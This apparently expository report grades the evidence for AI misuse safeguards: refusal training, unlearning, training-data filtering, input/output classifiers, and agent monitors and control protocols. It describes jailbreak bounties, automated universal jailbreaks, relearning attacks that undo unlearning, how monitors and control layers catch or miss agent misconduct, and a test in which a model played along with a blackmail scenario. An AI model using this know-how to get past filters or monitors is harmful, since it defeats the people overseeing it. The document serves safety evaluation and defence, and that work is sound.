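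The problem is less serious for direct requests. A tester's one-line request for help with a weapon can be word for word what a real user would send, so the model has little to suggest that it is being tested. Elaborate agent scenarios are much easier to recognise as artificial. They can also make a model look worse than it is. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude sometimes treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and played the part.

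### Grades for three situations

For ordinary users, the claim is that refusal training makes leading closed models refuse nearly all direct, single-message harmful requests while rarely refusing harmless ones. The evidence for this claim is graded low on the four-step scale. Anthropic's tests used fixed requests, which matters little here because ordinary users aren't trying to get around refusals, but the tests also lacked a comparison with a model without refusal training. The grade is no lower because three of the four models that FAR.AI tested answered almost no harmful requests sent without a jailbreak, although the companies' filters may have stopped some of them. Anthropic could easily strengthen the evidence by publishing its helpful-only model's score on the same requests. For agent tasks, the grade is very low because the figures come only from Anthropic's own small tests.

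The evidence that refusal training alone will stop determined attackers is rated very low. OpenAI's adaptive test of GPT-6 Astra comes closest to supporting this claim, but OpenAI ran the test itself and compared Astra only with older models. The evidence that refusal training can fail against these attackers is rated high, because each of AISI's universal jailbreaks got harmful help from a whole system, which meant defeating its refusal training too.

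For open-weight models, the strength of evidence is high that refusal training fails against anyone able to retrain the model, since Bengio and colleagues describe numerous released models that people have already modified in this way. Users who don't modify the model still get whatever protection the training gave it, but they are not the people a safeguard against misuse has to stop.

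## Unlearning and filtering of training data

Unlearning and data filtering are meant to keep a model safe even after someone has removed its refusals. A model with no information about pathogens would be little help to someone building a biological weapon, even if it never refused a request.

A model may answer questions about pathogens badly because the developer has only hidden the knowledge, leaving the facts in its weights (the numbers it learned in training) without the model using them. The developer may instead have removed the facts from the weights, which is the aim of unlearning, or the model may never have learned them, which is the aim of data filtering. Further training reveals whether the knowledge was hidden or missing, because a model recovers hidden knowledge quickly but has to learn missing knowledge from scratch.

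### How one unlearning method works

Researchers often compare new methods with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which dates from 2024. The developer takes a finished model and two collections of text, a "forget" set on the hazardous subject and a "retain" set on other subjects. As Rathi and Radford (2026) explain in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, RMU then trains the model to make its internal activity random on the forget set while preserving it on the retain set. In symbols, the training minimises

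(average of ‖*h*(*x*) − *c***u**‖² over the forget set) + α × (average of ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖² over the retain set)

Here *h*(*x*) is the activity in one layer of the model as it reads a text *x*, *h*₀(*x*) is the same layer's activity before unlearning, **u** is a random direction, *c* sets the size of the target, and α sets the weight given to the retain set. The first term pulls the activity towards the same meaningless target for all hazardous text, so the later layers receive little usable information. The second term penalises changes on harmless text.

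Neither part of this objective measures whether the facts are still in the weights. A model could do very well on it by detecting hazardous text and scrambling how it processes that text, while leaving the knowledge otherwise intact.

### How a data filter works

The best-documented filter is the one that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built for *Deep Ignorance*, a project of the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford. It has two stages:

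1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. A simple program then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of documents passed and got no further review.
2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, read the documents that the search had flagged. It approved those that were probably harmless, such as general biology, and rejected the rest.

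The keyword search takes little enough computing to run on hundreds of millions of documents, and the classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model did. The team tried two filters. The strong filter removed everything the search flagged, without using the classifier. The weak filter used the classifier only in the last phase of training, where it cut the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

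Removing whole documents discards harmless text and can miss a dangerous passage in an otherwise harmless article. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and found that token filtering reduced a model's medical ability as much as document filtering did, while doing less damage to its knowledge of biology.

Bengio and colleagues point out that no filter catches everything in large training datasets. Rathi and Radford found that mistakes weaken filtering, but that a poor classifier can still work well if the developer sets it to remove more text.

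### Why low scores aren't enough

Developers of both methods usually report how the model scores on questions about hazardous knowledge. The standard set for biology is WMDP-Bio, which consists of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote to be related to biological threats but fairly harmless. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so a model can score well above chance on the original questions without knowing any biology. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran another version that never shows the model the options side by side.

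A second measure is how much general ability the model keeps, since a developer could get a perfect score for ignorance of the hazardous subject by making the model useless. The third is resistance to relearning, which testers measure by training the model further on the hazardous subject and recording how much training it takes to restore the ability.

The relearning test is the most important test for distinguishing removal from suppression, and *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) provides unusually clear evidence of why. Glarou and Jaggi trained models from scratch with medicine as the forbidden subject and compared four treatments. The table gives their results for models with about a billion parameters. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the right answer, so a larger increase makes the model seem more ignorant.

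| Treatment | Increase in loss on medical questions | Further training needed to match an unfiltered model on medical text |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 0.23 million tokens |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million tokens |
| Document filtering, with suppression throughout training | 4.09 | 2.09 million tokens |

RMU looks best on the medical questions alone, but the model treated with it caught up after about a fourteenth as much further training as the model in the last row. Rathi and Radford saw something similar in a 1.8-billion-parameter model. RMU made the model much worse at predicting medical text than filtering did, but the RMU-treated model then recovered with less training than the filtered one.

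*Deep Ignorance* offers more direct evidence. Businesses often train open-weight models further on their own documents, so O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on encyclopaedia text unrelated to biological threats. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that redirects a model's internal activity on harmful text, but did not change the filtered models' scores. The new text could hardly have taught the circuit-broken model the biology, so the model must have had that knowledge all along.

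### The 2024 finding and later methods

By 2024, many unlearning methods scored well on the first two measures. That year, Deeb and Roger reported that relearning could recover more than 88% of the supposedly unlearned knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) interprets this result to mean that the methods only hid the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports another group's similar conclusion that unlearning was no more robust than ordinary safety training, since both mostly obscure what a model knows.

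Later methods tried to change the model more deeply. Some simulate an attacker during unlearning by searching for the small weight change that would best restore the knowledge and training the model to withstand it. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the earlier failures to models learning new activity that suppresses the old knowledge without removing it, and its method restricts which parts of a model unlearning can activate. It reports large improvements over earlier methods, but the 2024 methods also looked effective until other people attacked them.

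Other methods intervene during training. One concentrates knowledge of the hazardous subject in a small part of the model, which the developer can remove before release. Glarou and Jaggi's approach, the last row of the table, filters the data but also trains the model at regular intervals to get worse at predicting some of the removed documents. With a one-billion-parameter model, relearning took 2.09 million tokens, about twenty times as many as with filtering alone but only about 0.01% of the model's original training data.

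### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the full data and others on filtered data, using 550 billion tokens for each. The study's main strength is that the models were otherwise alike, so any difference between them must come from the filter or from chance.

Without any attack, the filtered models scored near chance on the version of the biology test that hides the options. Circuit breaking worked slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice version. Neither method had much effect on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, and the team saw no loss of ability outside biology. This doesn't rule out that the models became less useful to biologists. Glarou and Jaggi, who removed a much larger share of their data, found that filtering out medicine also made their models somewhat worse at biology.

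The main result is that the filtered models resisted relearning. When the team trained them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats, they improved but stayed well below the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps, so this was more than a tenfold improvement.

How much protection that gives in practice is debatable. The 305 million tokens are only about 1/1,800 of the original training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such training run costs about $50 and concludes that an attacker could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. That conclusion goes a little beyond the original result, since the attack didn't fully restore the models' scores. But O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge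 that an attacker who has paid for 10,000 steps can easily pay for more.

For an attacker, data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The hazardous-knowledge datasets and tests used in this research cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble. However, nobody has measured how much good data an attacker needs.

The study also found that, even without retraining, the filtered models answered questions well about a relevant scientific abstract included in the prompt. A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can therefore still use it if a user or a search tool supplies it. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination tested withstood the strongest attack. This limit can be useful for a closed model, because a company could give trusted researchers access to a database of sensitive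 material and withhold it from everyone else.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) played down the danger of information supplied to the model, reasoning that someone who can find it hardly needs the model. O'Brien (2026) has changed his mind. He knows how to code and still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments. He now worries that the paper was too optimistic, and says that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models. His argument adds no new data, but it is a good one, because the original reasoning fitted chatbots that mostly recited facts, and agents do much more than that.

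Filtering works better for some kinds of harm than others. Some researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models sometimes became easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so removing those documents removes it, whereas a model doesn't need any particular facts to be rude or obliging.

### Tests since then

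Several teams tested filtering again in 2026, all on smaller models than *Deep Ignorance* used. Rathi (Anthropic) and Radford (independent) trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest token-filtered model did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in subjects far from medicine.

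They also tested a common worry, that a model can't learn to refuse questions on a subject it knows nothing about. After refusal training, models trained with token filtering refused medical questions about twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data. But models trained with document filtering refused harmless questions nearly as often as medical ones.

Maiwald and colleagues, from AISI, Oxford and elsewhere, tested filtering on protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. At the largest size, filtering clearly reduced the model's ability to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins and hardly changed it for other proteins. But most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and several other families showed almost none. Further training on the missing proteins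 restored performance for at most about $80 of computing. They call filtering "moderately effective" but not durable.

Both teams found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, meaning that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens. In Maiwald and colleagues' tests, increasing model size still improved the filtered models' performance on viral proteins by about 36% as much as it improved the unfiltered models'. A large filtered model can therefore be more capable in the filtered subject than a small filtered model.

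Some readers of O'Brien's work raise a related objection, that a capable enough model could infer the missing knowledge from ordinary chemistry and biology. None of these experiments can settle this, because the models were far too weak to make such inferences. O'Brien has also noted that some OpenAI results are hard to reconcile with the positive findings.

Results vary widely on how much relearning a filter withstands. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model caught up after 0.10 million tokens, about 1/3,000 of what the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood. Their models were smaller, and they measured recovery by how well a model predicts medical papers. A model probably improves at this as soon as it picks up the papers' style and vocabulary, while answering specific questions requires facts. Until researchers agree on a measure, readers can infer little about a different model from a figure such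 as "10,000 steps".

### What developers have released

Many developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, say they filter their training data for safety. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed such statements in 2025 and found that none gave precise details of what the company had removed, how much it had removed, what method it had used, or how it had checked the result.

Developers of biological models have been more specific. Maiwald and colleagues report that Evo 2, which learns from genomes, was trained without data from viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and that a large set of viral proteins was removed from the training data of ESM3-open, a protein model. ESM3-open's developers showed that removing these proteins made the model substantially worse at predicting mutations in viral proteins. Other researchers found that training Evo 2 further on the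 missing genomes improved some of the abilities the filtering was meant to limit.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI has made the most detailed statement about filtering a large language model's training data. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model roughly 400 times the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from both the model's training text and its practice tasks. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

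Moonshot deserves credit for publishing a comparison with and without the mitigation, but the effect is small. With the mitigation, the model failed 19% of tasks instead of 9.5%, but it still solved four in five and did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3. O'Brien calls the results "pretty weak". Moonshot's stated aim, to avoid releasing weights that would extend the frontier of cyber capability, was also modest.

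It is doubtful whether Moonshot's filtering counts as never teaching the model about hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot removed the data from the middle and final stages of training, and infers that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3. If so, it may have learned much about hacking before the filtering began. Cybersecurity is also harder to filter out than virology because so much of it is ordinary programming. Neither account mentions a relearning test, the most important test for an open-weight model.

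Public evidence that any major developer has used unlearning in a released model is hard to find. This may be because unlearning works worst in open-weight models, where it would be most useful, while companies that keep their weights private can use filters and monitors instead.

### Separate grades for unlearning and filtering

Several teams have shown, on different models and methods, that unlearning can fail against someone who can retrain the model, so the evidence for this is graded high.

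Unlearning is claimed to make a model less able to answer hazardous questions from people who can only send it messages. The evidence for this claim is graded low. The tests compare models with and without unlearning, and outside groups have repeated them, but they cover research models and mostly use fixed questions. The grade for released models is very low because no one has published a test of them.

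The evidence that data filtering leaves a model substantially less knowledgeable about a chosen scientific subject, as long as nobody retrains the model or supplies the missing information, is graded low. Teams using different data and kinds of model agree on this effect, and *Deep Ignorance* has an excellent baseline. But all these experiments used models far smaller and weaker than the ones developers now worry about. A test of the same quality on a large released model, with outsiders trying to recover the knowledge, could raise the grade to high.

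The claim that filtering withstands retraining better than unlearning does also gets a low grade, for the same reason. The direction of the effect looks fairly dependable, but its size ranges from about 1.5 times to more than 10 times depending on the filter and the measure. The claim that filtering can still fail against someone with suitable data and a modest budget gets a high grade, because Maiwald and colleagues fully restored the filtered abilities of their protein models.

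Moonshot claims that removing training data reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, but the evidence for this is graded very low. The test compared the model with a baseline, but nobody tried to restore the missing ability, and only Moonshot has run the comparison. Outsiders can test the open-weight model, but they can't repeat the comparison unless Moonshot also shares the version it trained without the safeguards, which it has good reason not to publish.

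## Filters on inputs and outputs

A company that keeps its model's weights private can use filters on the model's inputs and outputs. A filter is a separate program, so the developer can retrain it within weeks without changing the model. This separation also means that filters do little for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filters.

### How a filter works

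Anthropic has published the most detail about how it builds its filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with a written policy listing what to block and what to allow. The paper calls this policy a constitution, but it is separate from the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The chemical weapons constitution allows explanations of school chemistry and prohibits help with purifying restricted chemicals. Listing permitted content helps stop the classifier from blocking every question about chemistry.

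The training examples are mostly synthetic. A model without refusal training generates requests in every category of the policy, with harmful and harmless answers. The team then has these translated, reworded and recast in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model generates new attacks. Harmless text from contractors helps limit false alarms.

In this design, one classifier reads the user's prompt and another reads the answer as the model produces it. After each token, the second classifier estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer. Users can read the answer as it is produced, but the system can't take back the part they have already seen.

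Developers also choose what happens after a hit. Some systems simply refuse, while Claude Fable 5 hands the request to a weaker model.

Newer filters also use the model's internal signals. As it processes each token, a model computes thousands of numbers, called activations, which partly reflect what the text is about. A linear probe turns them into a probability of harm:

probability = σ(**w** · **a** + *b*)

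Here **a** is the list of activations, **w** and *b* are weights learned from labelled examples, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The model has already computed **a**, so the probe adds almost no computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion operations. One odd token can produce a high score, so the researchers average the scores over 16 tokens during training.

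### Thresholds and false alarms

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate use. Suppose a chatbot handles a million conversations a day, and 100 of them are serious attempts at misuse. The table uses invented numbers to show one classifier at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful conversations missed, of 100 | Legitimate conversations flagged | Legitimate conversations blocked per day | Share of blocks that are false alarms |
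|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 5% | about 50,000 | 99.8% |
| Medium | 5 | 0.5% | about 5,000 | 98% |
| High | 20 | 0.05% | about 500 | 86% |

Most blocks are mistakes at every setting, even though the classifier is quite accurate, because there are 9,999 legitimate conversations for each harmful one. In general,

share of blocks that are correct = *rc* / [*rc* + (1 − *r*)*f*]

where *r* is the share of conversations that are harmful, *c* is the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* is the share of legitimate conversations that it flags. For half the blocks to be correct at the high threshold, the filter could wrongly flag only about one legitimate conversation in 12,500.

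A company that banned every user who triggered the medium setting would ban about 5,000 innocent people a day to catch 95 misusers. A single hit is therefore a poor reason to ban someone, though repeated hits may justify a closer look. But serious misuse does happen. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that some of the misuse it stopped could have supported biological weapons.

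Developers can measure false alarms much more easily than missed harm. They can count blocked requests and read complaints, but someone who gets past a filter has no reason to report it. Sharma and colleagues set their thresholds by first limiting false alarms, for example to an extra 0.5% on a public collection of real multi-turn conversations, and then choosing the settings that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits.

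### Constitutional Classifiers, 2025

Anthropic's first results came from different versions of the filter, which are easy to confuse. Anthropic tested the prototype in a two-month bug bounty, in which 183 active participants spent over 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic told them how the system was designed and offered up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a fault in the way Anthropic had installed the filter. But the prototype blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a usable product.

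The team then built a more practical version, limited to chemical weapons, and tested it with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The filter reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. That increase was not statistically significant, though refusals of chemistry questions rose more noticeably. The version with this low refusal rate had not been through the 3,000 hours of attacks.

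A public challenge in February 2025 came closer to testing both qualities at once. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people together spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got all eight answered in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, which real attackers would have to work out for themselves, and Anthropic left the filter unchanged all week. Both conditions favoured the attackers, so the result doesn't show how long the filter would have lasted if a team had been repairing it.

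Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer contributed, which developers seldom do. They replayed a sample of the bounty's attack prompts against several configurations. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training, 14% with refusal training, 2% when an input filter was added, and 0.5% when an output filter was added too. This is good evidence that the filters stopped far more of these attacks than refusal training did. The success rate was low even without safety training, probably because participants had altered the questions to get past the filter. Because the replayed prompts were fixed, the test can't show how attackers would have adapted to each configuration.

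Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. In an illustrative model, Sharma and colleagues assume an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, a figure based on their most successful participant. If the steps were independent, about one attacker in 165 would get detailed answers for every step of a ten-step process. Independence is the weak assumption, since a jailbreak that works on one question will often work on a similar one.

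### Constitutional Classifiers++, 2026

Further testing exposed weaknesses in judging prompts and answers separately. Cunningham and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that evaluates each answer together with its prompt. This required more compute, so they added a less compute-intensive classifier to screen all exchanges and pass on only the suspicious ones. In the final system, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe screens exchanges and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores.

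The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

| System | Computing cost, previous generation = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
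| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The evidence for a large reduction in added computing is convincing. Anthropic reports that the final system adds roughly 1%, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

Anthropic also reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% with the early 2025 version to 0.05% with the final system. The drop from the previous generation in the table is about a third, and both intermediate designs refused less. Even at 0.05%, most refusals are probably false alarms. If one query in 10,000 were harmful and the filter caught them all, only a fifth of its blocks would be correct.

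The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker than it looks in the table. The system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but that rate is based on one discovery. If the final system were no more robust than the previous generation, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable about 15% of the time. This calculation treats attempts as independent, which they aren't, so the real uncertainty is larger. It is more useful to know that the one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, and that no participant found a universal jailbreak.

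Bounty participants also found no jailbreak that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. A reader who knew only the bounty's result would have thought the system much safer than it was.

### OpenAI's layered biological safeguards

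In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a two-stage filter that checks users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools, and its final answers. A fast classifier first decides whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model compares the content with a written taxonomy of biological threats and decides whether the user may see it. OpenAI calls this second model a monitor, but it counts as a filter here because it blocks content in real time.

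OpenAI says the filter runs on all of the agent's traffic. Such coverage isn't automatic. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) reports a large gap in Anthropic's coverage.

In OpenAI's tests, the topic classifier caught 96.0% of biology content, and the reasoning model caught 83.8% of harmful content in a set of difficult cases. The reasoning model checks only what the classifier passes on, so the filter misses any harmful content that either stage misses. If both rates applied to the same material and the errors were independent, the filter would catch about 80%. The reasoning model presumably catches more on easier material, because the test deliberately included jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version.

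Of the items the reasoning model flagged in this test, 64.7% were harmful. This share, the model's precision, could be very different on real traffic because it depends on how common harmful content is. If half the test cases were harmful, the model must have wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless ones. Many of the harmless cases were borderline by design, so the model should wrongly flag a much smaller share of ordinary biology questions. OpenAI says it accepts more false alarms in order to catch more harmful content.

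OpenAI also tested the agent's refusal training alone. The model responded safely to 87.9% of the prompts that biosafety experts had written to defeat it. OpenAI doesn't give the figure with the filter on, so readers can't tell how many of the remaining 12.1% the filter would have stopped.

Several groups attacked the combined safeguards. Sixteen experienced testers with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds. OpenAI fixed these or decided on review that the content was allowed. FAR.AI spent 40 hours and found three partial vulnerabilities, none of which defeated every layer. AISI, working mostly on earlier versions and with inside information, found seven universal attacks in four rounds. OpenAI patched all seven but published the card before AISI had tested the updated system.

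A test with novices is harder to interpret. People with scientific training outside biology took quizzes on making two biological agents, with and without ChatGPT agent. With it, average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on one quiz and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on the other. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a modest one. No one took the quizzes using ChatGPT agent without its safeguards, so the small differences could mean either that the safeguards worked or that ChatGPT agent would not have helped much anyway.

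### The automated attack of 2026

In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that got past leading deployed classifiers, which had survived thousands of hours of human testing. That testing is still evidence about how well the classifiers resist people working mostly by hand, but it no longer supports a claim that they resist experts with automated tools. For the versions it defeated, the attack disproves that claim rather than just lowering its grade.

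By June, Anthropic was relying on more than the filter's resistance to attack, though AISI's result may or may not have been the reason. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that universal jailbreaks will probably be found eventually. The company aimed to make them very expensive and to detect and shut down successful attacks quickly. It also began keeping customers' Fable data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which it said had real costs for its business with customers.

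Anthropic also widened what it calls the safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks anyway. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter may then reach only harmless material. Anthropic says the jailbreaks reported by the end of June, including the one Amazon's researchers found, were of this minor kind.

### The revisions to Fable 5's filters

The wide margin blocked a lot of legitimate work. The security publication CSO reported that when Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the security training organisation SANS Institute, submitted routine incident response, detection and basic forensic tasks, they were sent to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

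Anthropic's published rules suggest that at least some of these blocks were mistakes. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Fable 5's filters should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk uses, such as penetration testing, which has legitimate purposes but looks the same as an attack. They allow many low-risk requests but block a large share of them as part of the margin. They should allow benign work, such as debugging and incident response.

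The first revision, a classifier that Anthropic introduced on 30 June to block Amazon's technique, also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic accepted the extra false alarms to close this one gap, and said it would work on reducing them later.

Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost every biology query blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that dangerous and useful research can look alike. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. But the filter also blocked people trying to understand a symptom or laboratory result, students with ordinary questions, and health professionals doing clinical work.

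For the August revision, Anthropic rewrote the policy with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier. These changes produced the 85% fall in biology blocks. The filter still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

A developer can reduce blocks by raising the threshold for blocking, which also lets more harm through, or by training a classifier to better distinguish harmful from harmless requests, which doesn't necessarily do so. Anthropic describes its revision mainly as an improvement to the classifier. It says it verified that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but doesn't report how much of this research the classifier catches. The 85% figure therefore measures the benefit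 to users, but the effect on safety is unknown.

Anthropic estimated that, with the cybersecurity filters for Fable 5.1, released in September, Claude Code users would see about 60% fewer interventions per session. Kelly, writing for a software vendor, quotes this estimate and treats it as a 60% fall in false positives, but an intervention can be correct. Kelly also reports that Fable 5.1 is allowed to identify software vulnerabilities but not to develop ways to exploit them, so some of the fall may come from allowing more kinds of work rather than from better accuracy. Anthropic says that false positives fell, but that these filters still trigger more readily than those on Claude Opus 5.

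Blocking too much can also reduce safety. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models as saying his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safeguard interventions. If those users move to models with weaker safeguards, the stricter filter screens less of the traffic it was built for.

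### Grades for low-effort and expert attackers

For low-effort attackers, the claim is that a filter stops people with a few hours and mostly public techniques from getting detailed answers to most of a set of weapons questions in a chat. The evidence for Anthropic's January 2026 system is graded moderate. The test was adaptive, covered the system guarding Sonnet 4.5, and used an unguarded model's answers as the baseline. Participants had more time than low-effort attackers would, and they found only one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. The grade is one level below high because Anthropic designed, ran and scored the test itself.

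The same claim gets a low grade for the filters on the Fable 5 models. Anthropic has changed these filters repeatedly since their main tests and has not published how much harmful content the revised versions catch. FAR.AI's leaderboard offers some independent support, but its attacks were static and it included no tests with the filters off. OpenAI's filters also get a low grade because the company has published no comparison of the same attacks with and without them.

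Several confirmed attacks show that experts with automated tools can defeat filters, so that claim gets a high grade, and the claim that filters reliably stop such experts gets a very low one. The more modest claim that filters make experts work much longer gets a low grade. It is consistent with AISI's testing of one model, where finding a universal jailbreak took hours for biology but only minutes for other harmful requests. However, nobody has published how long the same experts need on the same biology questions with the filter switched off.

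## Monitors and control protocols

Filters check what passes between a user and a model. An AI agent may work for hours between messages, running code and using other systems, and it can do harm that no user asked for. Developers use monitors to catch such harm. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) says that AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally. Many of the techniques are new, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls their efficacy and limits "poorly understood".

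### What a monitor sees and when it acts

A monitor can review an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or signals from inside the model. The actions are the commands the agent runs and the results it gets back. They show what the agent did, but often not whether it had permission.

An agent's reasoning may reveal a bad plan before the agent carries it out, but it can also be incomplete or wrong. Developers can also accidentally make it less informative. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that a fraction of its training runs had trained on the model's reasoning. The company tries hard to avoid this because it might teach a model to hide its real thinking.

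Internal signals, such as the activations that some filters use, don't depend on what the model writes, but they are hard to interpret. When Anthropic used them to study one misbehaving model, they gave only weak evidence that its statements were more confident than its internal state.

Some monitors check an action before it runs. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews each proposed action that no explicit rule already allows. If it denies the action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent can try something else. After three denials in a row, the user has to decide. Offline monitors read the transcript of a run after it ends. They can be slower and more thorough because nobody is waiting for them, but they can't prevent the first harm.

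### How a control protocol combines the layers

Anthropic's rules for outside partners who run cybersecurity evaluations, published in August 2026, work much like a control protocol:

1. The agent works in a closed environment, by default without internet access, and the partner verifies this before every evaluation.
2. The instructions state which systems and actions are off limits.
3. A monitor that has these limits reviews the agent's reasoning, actions and network activity as the run proceeds.
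4. If the agent breaks the limits, the monitor ends the run and alerts a person.

For its own evaluations, Anthropic has built a classifier that also blocks the action before it runs. AISI made similar changes after its own incident that summer. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter internet controls, real-time monitoring and redesigned evaluations.

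The layers are useful mainly because one may work when another fails. Anthropic admits that before the 2026 incidents it had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment. Nothing else stopped the agents when that configuration was wrong.

### Recall, false alarms and time to response

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags. It can mean the share of harmful actions flagged or the share of harmful runs with at least one flag. If a harmful run has 300 actions and the monitor independently flags each with a 1% chance, the run has about a 95% chance of getting at least one flag. A developer could therefore report recall of 1% or 95% for the same monitor. The higher figure is only useful if there are few false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions, about 26% of harmless runs of the same length will also get at least one flag. At 10,000 such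 runs a day, reviewers would have to check about 2,600 of them.

Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes done this with automated flags on training environments, the artificial tasks its models practise on. As a result, flawed environments stayed in training longer. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

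Time to response includes the time taken to notice a problem and the time taken to contain it. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and AISI contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. That hour covers only containment, and the agents' activity had already been "sustained" by the time it was discovered.

A monitor also has to be running. A rough formula for the share of harmful runs that a monitoring system stops in time is

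coverage × recall × share of correct flags that people or software act on in time

With 90% coverage, 80% recall and timely action on 90% of correct flags, the combined rate is about 65%. High recall can't compensate for a large gap in coverage or timely action.

### Why tests use staged cases

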